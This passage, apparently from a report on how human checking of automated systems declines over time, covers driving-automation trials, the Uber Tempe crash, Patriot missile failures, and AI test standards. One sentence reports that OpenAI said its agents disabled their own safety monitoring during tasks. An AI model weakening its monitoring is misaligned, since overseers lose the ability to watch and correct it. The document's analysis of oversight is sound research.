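*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again, counting only highway driving above 25 mph. With Pilot Assist on, drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5 percent of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two. The odds of having both hands off rose about tenfold in the study's statistical model. A figure of 17 appears in the results as a comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks. IIHS's original article had also compared hands-off driving with manual driving, so the comparison given in the correction note may be wrong.

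The researchers also analysed very little driving. Their footage covered 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist use across all ten drivers in the first two weeks and 1.0 hours in the last two. That puts the total time with both hands off the wheel at about half a minute at first and just under four minutes later. One or two people could account for most of that change.

Reagan and colleagues added 19 drivers, for a total of 29, and grouped them by the software version in their cars. Group A was the original ten. Group B drove after an update that kept the automatic steering active on more stretches of road, and group C drove after another update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on distracting tasks such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

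| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist (early, late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. In the last two weeks, they were more distracted with it than without it. A tester who stopped after the first two weeks might have concluded that Pilot Assist made people more attentive.

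Distraction hardly rose in group C, because these drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Their software was different, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove a lot on highways and changed the training, which stressed the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that people who often drive where the system works well may adapt to it sooner. The change in training could also explain the difference, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

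Drivers in group C were distracted for a third of their total time with Pilot Assist, but they actively manipulated a phone for less than 1 percent of that total time. The study also counted simply holding a phone or pressing controls on the steering wheel as a distraction. In group B, the whole increase came from activities such as eating and grooming, and use of electronics fell. Group B used Pilot Assist so little in the last two weeks that the 24.7 percent of time its drivers were distracted amounts to about nine minutes.

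Some of the increase in groups A and B may also come from a change in who was using the system. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up. If so, the later hours came mostly from people who liked it, and average distraction could rise even if no driver became less careful. The auto-approve curves for Claude Code have the same weakness.

### Learning what the sensor requires

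IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a trial with 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and used its Autopilot system. At the time, Autopilot checked the driver's attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the car displayed a reminder, followed by increasingly urgent alarms. As a last resort, the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

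In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while escalations fell by 64 percent. Video showed that around the time of each reminder, drivers spent more of their time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They had learned how to keep reminders from escalating, so the drop in escalations alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive.

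The number of initial reminders is also a poor measure of attention. During about half of all warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Without the cameras, the researchers would have had two misleading counts that supported opposite conclusions.

Nudging the steering wheel, like clicking "yes" in a permission prompt, is supposed to show that a person is attentive. People can learn to do both without being attentive, and the Tesla drivers learned to do so with the wheel in less than a month.

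### What the driving trials leave open

These trials give better evidence of how behaviour changes than most records of coding agents, because the researchers observed the same people over several weeks. But the trials included only 43 drivers, and the 29 in the Volvo trials were mostly well-educated people from one metropolitan area. The data are also old. The 2025 journal article uses driving recorded between November 2016 and May 2019, in 2017 cars.

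Other field research is mixed. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks with partly automated cars. They found that driving with partial automation took more mental effort than manual driving, and that it had become less demanding with practice only on the simpler of the highways tested. Reagan and colleagues call for research on what makes drivers adapt differently, such as how well they know the route.

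The researchers also did not measure how many hazards or system errors the drivers missed. The trials suggest that the share of time people spend checking can fall, but they do not show how many more errors go uncaught as a result. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether people drive more safely with partial automation than without it. Eating while the car keeps its lane should be safer than eating while steering, but drivers may also eat more often when the car is keeping its lane, and nobody has yet worked out which effect is larger.

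### The operator's role in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

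The car was designed to do all the driving on a mapped route. Its operator sat in the driver's seat and had to monitor the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had to take over in an emergency and use a tablet to note anything unusual.

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made recording simple enough. This also let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have spotted a hazard or reminded the first to watch the road.

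The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, her phone was there, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The table combines the car's data with the video of her face.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
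|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
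| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not alert her when the wait began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard even to soften the impact. As in Bainbridge's account, the designers left the operator the cases their system handled worst.

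Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash as well. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But in the crash, the alert came only a fifth of a second before impact. Even an alert at the start of the emergency would have given her just 1.2 seconds.

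### How far complacency explains the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture.

Uber could have detected the problem because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's video before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance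 award for the last quarter of 2017.

"Complacency" may not be the right word for watching television at work. The NTSB itself called her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, a clear example of deliberate distraction. Its case for complacency relies partly on earlier research, including flight simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The NTSB did not compare her behaviour on this trip with that on her first trips, so its report does not establish that she gradually stopped checking, and she might have used her phone from the beginning.

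The car loses its last safeguard whether an operator looks away because she trusts it, because she is bored or because she never took the rule seriously, so the reason may matter little to her employer. Uber should have concluded from the 18 known violations that it could not count on every operator to watch the road.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the second operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber had restored the earlier division of work and begun to check whether people kept to it. Some car regulations now require driver-assistance systems to make similar checks.

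### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*. The criminal case first went to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county, because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. Polk (2019) wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she did not give her reasons. She returned the case to the local office to consider other charges.

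Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video probably did not depict events accurately. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests. Visibility mattered for the operator because she could have done less on a darker road.

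Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account, saying she had been looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Five months before the crash, however, Uber had made her responsible for both watching the road and recording events on the tablet, which required her to look away from the road.

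In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may wrongly assign responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. In a passage quoted in John Naughton's *Observer* column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, she explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Naughton applies the term to the Uber operator, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France aircraft.

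The Tempe case fits the idea in some ways. Uber, not the operator, controlled how the software classified pedestrians, whether it braked in an emergency, whether Volvo's system was on and how many people sat in the car, yet Uber faced no criminal charge. But the operator had a steering wheel and a brake, and she would probably have had time to use them if she had been watching. She therefore had some real control and deserved some of the blame. The stronger criticism of the outcome is that the criminal law dealt only with her share of the blame.

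The NTSB did not treat her as the only cause. By regulation, it does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. It can therefore describe everything that contributed to an accident, while a court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime.

A moral crumple zone can also weaken assurance before an accident happens. An organisation that expects a named operator or reviewer to take the blame has less reason to find out whether that person still checks the system.

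### Trust in the Patriot missile system

The US Army as a whole came to trust its Patriot air defence system, which can operate semi-autonomously or autonomously, and passed that trust on to its crews. According to *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a paper on testing whether people trust AI systems appropriately, the Army knew the autonomous mode had problems when used against aircraft but considered it suitable for defence against missiles under human oversight.

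The US Army reported that Patriot succeeded against most of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged in the 1991 Gulf War. But Patriot failed to engage one missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, and there were reports of repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. An unpublished report predicted future trouble. Despite these warning signs, the Army and its main contractor praised and trusted the system.

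Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, testers carried out a few aircraft intercepts, tracked live aircraft over tens of passes, and ran hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in the tests.

The difference in scale between testing and real operations is a serious problem by itself. Suppose testers had run 300 simulated flights and Patriot had not wrongly engaged any friendly aircraft. They could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of such mistakes was below about 1 percent, which could still mean up to 300 mistakes over 30,000 sorties. Two mistakes in 30,000 sorties is a rate of one in 15,000, and ruling out a rate that high with the same confidence would take about 45,000 flights without a mistake. Many real sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did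 was higher than this average.

In 2003, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. *Developing AI Trust* argues that the crews had the time and means to recognise that the tracks were not missiles and stop the engagement, but had learned in training to trust the system rather than question it.

Success against missiles is weak evidence that a system can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust had low functional specificity. But crews who hesitated over a real missile risked another attack like the one on the barracks.

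The case is a less clear example of people checking less over time. *Developing AI Trust* describes how institutional confidence grew but doesn't measure how carefully crews examined tracks in 1991 and in 2003. It also notes that many factors contributed to each loss and that removing any one would have prevented it. If training mattered as much as the paper suggests, testers could have found the problem without waiting for crews to become complacent. They could have shown newly trained crews a false missile track and counted how many stopped the engagement.

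AI agents can also change the division of work themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### From single accidents to rates

A good accident report can reconstruct how several failures combined, which is hard to do in a laboratory or from usage records. The Tempe data were detailed enough for investigators to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. An attentive operator or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber calculated that its later software would have prevented it. These comparisons identify where a safeguard was missing and can help testers choose which situations to test.

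But investigators start from a crash, so they rarely see the lapses that had no consequences. The Tempe operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. It came about 23 minutes before she hit Herzberg, on the same stretch of road. Nothing happened that time, and the lapse is on record only because of the crash on the next lap.

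In 2020, IIHS's Ian Reagan said that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation that the institute had seen. This is good evidence that disengagement contributes to such crashes, but it doesn't show how often drivers disengage. To use invented figures, if drivers were inattentive 30 percent of the time and this made a crash 10 times as likely, inattentive drivers would have about 81 percent of the crashes. The share would be the same if drivers were inattentive only 5 percent of the time but this made a crash 80 times as likely. A regulator would want to know which is true but could not tell from crash reports alone.

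*Developing AI Trust* uses US government data to argue that excessive trust has probably led to more than 700 crashes involving automated driving. However many crashes are counted, a record that the automation was on does not show that the driver trusted it too much. Turning the count into a rate would also require knowing how far people drove with the automation on and how often they stopped watching without crashing.

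Uber could have estimated such a rate for its own operators. It recorded only the video checks that found a violation, so nobody can say whether the 18 offenders came from 20 checks or 2,000. Watching one randomly chosen hour of video for each of its 254 operators in Tempe would have taken 254 hours and given Uber a reasonable idea of how often the operators, its last safeguard, were looking at the road.

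## What AI and defence test guidance says about changing roles

Since the National Academies committee reported in 2023, the US Department of Defense has published a manual and a guidebook on testing AI, the international standards bodies have issued a specification on controlling it, and the European Union has passed a law that covers human oversight. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers still check an AI system can now consult these documents, but they provide a standard test only if they mention roles that change in use, require a test of those roles, give a measure and set a pass mark for the system.

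The documents also differ in whether they are binding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, binds US defence programmes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act binds companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

Standards bind people only when a law or contract refers to them. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a technical specification, which is similar to a full international standard.

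Guidance is advisory, and it includes the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a set of test frameworks that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced in May 2024, and the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The National Academies reports are research recommendations, which are also not binding.

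| Document | Force | Mentions changing roles? | Requires a test of them? | Gives a measure? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual | Binding | No | No, but requires an evaluation of human-machine teaming | Comes close: whether users spot and react to unexpected behaviour | No |
| Department of Defense guidebook | Guidance | Yes | No | Suggests candidates | Not for teaming |
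| CDAO framework on users | Guidance | Yes, as users losing engagement | No, but suggests evaluating users after release | Trust compared with performance | Not in its recommended actions |
| ISO/IEC specification | Technical specification | Yes, as transfer of control | Covers tests of control | Cost of a transfer, such as time | Introduction refers only to "reasonable" limits |
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Asks organisations to define roles | No | No | No |
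| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding | No, but covers over-reliance | No | No | No |

The 2023 statement is therefore too broad. Official guidance now identifies the problem and suggests ways to study it, but the two binding rules do not mention it. Britain's Ministry of Defence and NATO have their own guidance, so these six documents are not enough to establish whether any military has such a test.

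### The Pentagon's manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires the test strategy for an AI-enabled system to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Among other things, testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The share of errors a reviewer catches measures something close to this last ability. A tester could meet that requirement by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the crew stopped.

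Testing must also continue after a system enters service. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger further operational tests, and the test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes to "design or environment" that may call for them. A crew that has stopped examining the system's proposals has not changed the design or, on an ordinary reading, the environment. The manual also requires programmes to list the measures they will need to evaluate again as the system evolves, and gives new sensors, new data and new data feeds as examples of that evolution.

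A determined programme manager could still read the manual as covering role shifts. It requires testers to support the evaluation of "any changes" to operational effectiveness during service, and mentions model updates and drift only as examples of causes. If more of the system's mistakes get past the crew, the system has become less effective, whatever the reason. The manager could write a trigger such as "test again if the median time spent on each proposal falls by half". However, a list of triggers that covered only software and data would also comply with the manual.

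The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices. It also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and code, until test procedures for it mature. Agents built on language models therefore fall outside the binding rule, even though users can widen an agent's job just by giving it a different instruction.

### The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing

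The Department of Defense guidebook, from February 2025, comes closest to the committee's concern. It explains that roles in human-machine teams were essentially fixed until recently, but that shifting responsibilities are becoming more relevant and "will need to be addressed". It does not lay down a procedure for addressing them. It describes the assessment of such teams as new and incomplete, and offers three groups of candidate measures:

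- **Team perspective:** what each member knows about the situation, and how accurate that knowledge is.
- **Cooperative behaviour:** how members pass work and control to each other, and whether they keep pursuing the same objectives.
- **Resourcing:** whether each member has what it needs, such as electrical power for the machine and attention for the person.

In one example in the guidebook, a person and an AI-managed sensor watch a large area together. They might both watch the whole area or split it, and the split might be fixed or change over time. If it can change, it has to be clear which of them decides when it does. A tester could turn this into a useful trial by recording each time the boundary moved, which of them moved it, whether the other noticed, and whether any part of the area went unwatched.

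Such a trial would catch open changes to the division of work, but detecting silent lapses requires measuring attention. The guidebook calls equipment for measuring where attention is focused "essential". An eye tracker could show that an operator approved a proposal without looking at it, but not whether she thought about a proposal she did look at.

The guidebook also covers designs in which a person monitors an AI system for safety. That monitoring must stay effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. The guidebook cannot enforce this condition. Testers can create a heavy workload in an hour, but testing the effects of boredom takes long trials, which a team on a tight schedule is likely to cut.

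### What the human-systems table asks for

The guidebook also summarises CDAO's framework on human-systems integration, the branch of engineering that fits systems to their users. The framework recommends an action for each of 13 concepts, and five of these actions could help testers deal with changing roles.

| Concept | Recommended action | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | Require programmes to submit their division of tasks for evaluation | Records which division of work the testers assumed |
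| Trust and reliance | Measure users' trust across operating conditions and compare it with performance | Could reveal growing over-reliance if repeated |
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what users know about the system's limits | Could reveal confidence carried over to unsuitable tasks |
| Emergence | Fund free-play tests and follow up unexpected behaviour | Lets users divide the work as they choose |
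| Training quality | Assess training on representative users, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews | Avoids relying on unusually careful reviewers |

The action on function allocation may be the most useful. The programme submits the division of work as part of its assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for use. If, according to that document, an analyst confirms every detection, an inspector can visit the unit a year later and check whether analysts still do. But the table does not include resubmitting the allocation when practice changes, so this action alone records only how the work was divided at the time of submission.

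The framework goes further on systems already in service. Users often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, so test strategies "should consider post-fielding evaluations" of both the AI and its users. This is the most direct passage in the six documents about people who gradually stop checking. But a test team could consider such an evaluation, decide against it, and still have followed the advice.

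The framework also recommends that training continue during service and adapt to changes in the AI's behaviour. Because roles shift, training should arguably adapt to changes in the users' behaviour as well. A crew that has used the same software for a year may need more practice at spotting its errors than a crew that has just received an update.

### Calibrated trust and the concept of employment

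A concept of employment describes how units intend to use a system. Developers of AI systems often revise it along with the design, and the Department of Defense guidebook encourages testers to take part early, while both can still change. The guidebook says that any concept of employment depends on users having properly calibrated trust.

The guidebook says that people may trust automation too much or avoid it even when it performs well. It also notes that responses to AI vary greatly between people and in the same person over time. It suggests training users, restricting who can use the system, or both. Selection helps with differences between people but does little about changes within a person, because someone who checks the AI's output carefully when selected may no longer do so after a year of sound results.

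A concept of employment could address this by stating how much checking it assumes and what the unit should do if checking falls below that level. The guidebook does recommend that testers and users agree on performance thresholds that trigger intervention once a system is in the field. These thresholds are meant for changes in the system or its operating environment, and each programme sets its own.

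### Transfer of control in general AI guidance

The NIST framework calls for organisations to define and differentiate people's roles in using and overseeing AI, and to monitor systems in production. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A company that follows it would record who reviews a coding agent's work and monitor how the agent performs, but could decide for itself whether to monitor the reviewer as well.

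A specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, describes one kind of role shift more exactly. It defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent. In a transfer of control, one agent releases a set of "control points", such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. The specification also covers the time and other resources a transfer takes, and uncertainty on either side.

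Testers could compare the time available for a handover with the time people need. This would have shown that the alert in the Tempe crash came too late, but not that the operator was looking away from the road.

The definition of a transfer also does not cover the programmer who stops reading her agent's requests. She is no longer exercising control as the specification defines it, because she does not compare the output with anything. But no transfer has occurred, because she still has the approval button and nobody has taken it over.

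ISO/IEC state that the effectiveness of control can be tested, and the specification has clauses on functional testing and on validation, including retrospective validation. A system counts as controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Both conditions concern the system, so an agent with a log that nobody reads and a stop button that nobody presses could meet them. This limits what the specification can establish, but it isn't a mistake, because the specification describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

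A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends the specification to human control and monitoring, and may address the user more directly. It reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, in November 2025, and the German enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. As its title indicates, the document is guidance, so it would be binding only if a law or contract made it so.

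### Article 14 and the European standards

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the requirements of Article 14. People overseeing a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide when not to use it, and override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

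These provisions concern what overseers are able to do. A reviewer who is able to reject any recommendation may still reject none. A company could show that its stop button works and its interface is clear without finding out how many errors its customers' reviewers catch.

Awareness of risks is also a weak substitute for checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did not seem to be more careful about approvals. Warning users about automation bias is therefore poor evidence that they resist it.

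In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the law's division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric between providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers must enable awareness of the bias. This division matters for role shifts because a provider designs the approval screen, but the deployer's staff decide, months later, how carefully to read it. The provider may never see a change in how staff read the screen, and the deployer may assume that the product's compliance covers it.

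Other parts of the Act are more promising, because they require providers of high-risk systems to test those systems against metrics and thresholds the providers define beforehand, and to collect performance data after sale. A provider could choose the uncaught error rate as one of those metrics and keep measuring it among customers, but the Act doesn't require this.

Most of the high-risk rules, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It wanted to give companies time to use the supporting standards, which were late.

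Those standards are supposed to turn the law's general terms into something companies can follow. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists the "harmonised" standards that companies may use to show they comply with the law. These standards were still being prepared in February 2026.

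Two parts of CEN's planned *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) bear on changing roles, and one of them covers logging. The framework went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date for that step, and CEN's entry listed it as not harmonised under the Act. Logs could help reveal lapses in checking if they recorded what reviewers did and how long they took, but not if they covered only the AI's actions.

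The other part covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. It contains requirements as well as guidance, so it is the most likely of these documents to include a definite test for Article 14. But DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the final version keeps that focus, it may cover how a company should design for oversight more fully than how a customer should check whether oversight still happens.

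### Why the gap persists

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. The Department of Defense guidebook is itself inconsistent, describing measures of human-machine teaming as "still evolving" in one chapter but referring in a later one to "established metrics" for the quality of interactions between people and machines. It also reports that CDAO sees a need for new survey scales for several of its 13 concepts, and that no ready-made measures exist for emergent behaviour or for the effect of an AI system's explanations.

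Calibrated trust is a sound idea that is hard to turn into a test. Under CDAO's framework, as the guidebook describes it, trust is properly calibrated when users' reliance on a system matches its performance. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer accepts those 95 and rejects the 5 errors. A careless reviewer who rejects 5 cases at random also accepts 95. Both reviewers' rates of reliance match the system's performance, so a test that compared only those rates would pass them both. But on average, the careless reviewer accepts 4.75 of the 5 errors and rejects 4.75 correct results.

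Counting the errors reviewers catch avoids this problem, but a pass mark for it can also mislead. A standard could, for example, require reviewers to catch at least 80 percent of errors.

| System | AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncaught error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 0.20% | Pass |
| B | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | Fail |

System B fails even though only a quarter as many errors get through. A limit on the uncaught error rate would rank the two systems correctly, but no single limit could suit both a tool that sorts photographs and one that proposes military targets. It is therefore much easier for a standard covering all AI systems to specify how to measure the rate than to set a limit on it.

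Setting a limit for one kind of system would still require evidence about how uncaught errors lead to harm, and little exists. Neither the driving trials nor most of the coding records included a count of uncaught errors. According to the guidebook, the link between team members' resources, including attention, and the team's effectiveness is also relatively unstudied.

The guidebook warns against ambiguous requirements, such as that people and AI together do at least as well as people alone. This could mean matching the best human or the average one, at their peak or on an ordinary day. Human performance varies most on the sort of tasks that organisations are likely to give to AI.

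Money is another obstacle. Measuring how well users understand a developing situation takes more than a questionnaire, and CDAO's framework advises test teams not to commit to it unless they will get adequate resources. Programmes also have to keep test teams and equipment after a system enters service, which they would not have done in the past. Evaluating users comes out of the same budget as retraining models and monitoring drift, and a drop in a model's accuracy is easier to notice than a problem with how people use it.

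Products change faster than standards can be written. Anthropic began changing Claude Code's default to auto mode while the German enquiry on human oversight was still open. However, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not normally cover a coding agent, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act.

### Whether general guidance is enough

Some testers might reasonably argue that they need no new standard, because the Department of Defense manual already requires an evaluation of human-machine teaming and criteria for retesting. The guidebook adds candidate measures, a written division of tasks and the suggestion to evaluate users after release. A competent team could combine these by recording who checks what, counting the errors that ordinary users catch, deciding which changes in behaviour should prompt a new test, and repeating the count during service. Outside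 defence, a company could do much the same under the NIST framework or the EU Act.

A detailed standard could do harm if it relied on a poor measure. Drivers in the IIHS trial learned to satisfy the Tesla's steering-wheel sensor without paying attention. If a standard required a minimum reading time for each approval, reviewers might learn to wait before clicking "yes", and the records would look better even if the reviews were no more careful. Until researchers know which measures remain reliable when people have a reason to satisfy them, flexible guidance has an advantage.

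This view is right about what careful organisations can do, but it relies on them choosing to do it. Uber could have checked its operators by video but rarely did. Two defence programmes could both comply with the current documents even if one measured its crews' checking every six months and the other never looked at it again after the first operational test. A commander who received both systems would have no common result for comparing them.

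The lack of evidence is a good reason not to set a universal pass mark yet, but a much weaker reason not to require measurement. A rule could require organisations to state how much checking their test result assumed, measure it again during service and report the difference. Those reports would supply much of the evidence needed to set sensible thresholds, which regulators could decide separately for each kind of use.

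## How rules for cars, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants treat changing roles

Regulators of cars, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants usually know what a machine is for and who will use it, so their rules can be more exact than general AI guidance. Car rules are the most exact. For one kind of self-driving feature, a tester can time a change of roles and decide whether the car passes.

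### Fixed levels of driving automation

Car rules commonly refer to J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it helps with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout, as in the IIHS trials. From level 3 up, the car does all the driving while the feature is on. At level 3, a person may still have to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car can bring itself to safety without help but drives itself only in certain conditions, while a level 5 car can drive itself wherever a person could drive.

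The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for role shifts. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which sets rules for level 2 systems, only a system at level 3 or above may let the driver disengage from driving.

Like the older levels of automation, the J3016 levels describe the design rather than what people do. If a driver reads her messages at level 2, J3016 specifies the duty she has neglected, but not how often drivers neglect it.

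### A handover with a time limit

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 feature. The car drives itself within its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may stop watching the road but must remain available. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand".

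If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks it did not know about, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. The regulation specifies the steps that follow.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual warning plus a sound or a vibration, suspend entertainment on its built-in displays, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and include one the driver can feel |
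| If the driver responds | Give her control, for example once she holds the wheel and the car confirms that she is attentive |
| 10 seconds or later, if she does not respond | Start to bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Stay where it is until someone drives it manually, and keep the feature off until the next engine start |

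At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching it. A car that holds its speed until it begins to brake must therefore signal at least 520 metres ahead.

The car cannot always give that much notice of unexpected roadworks. Until the driver takes over, it must keep driving safely, which includes stopping if something blocks the lane. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop without the ten-second wait.

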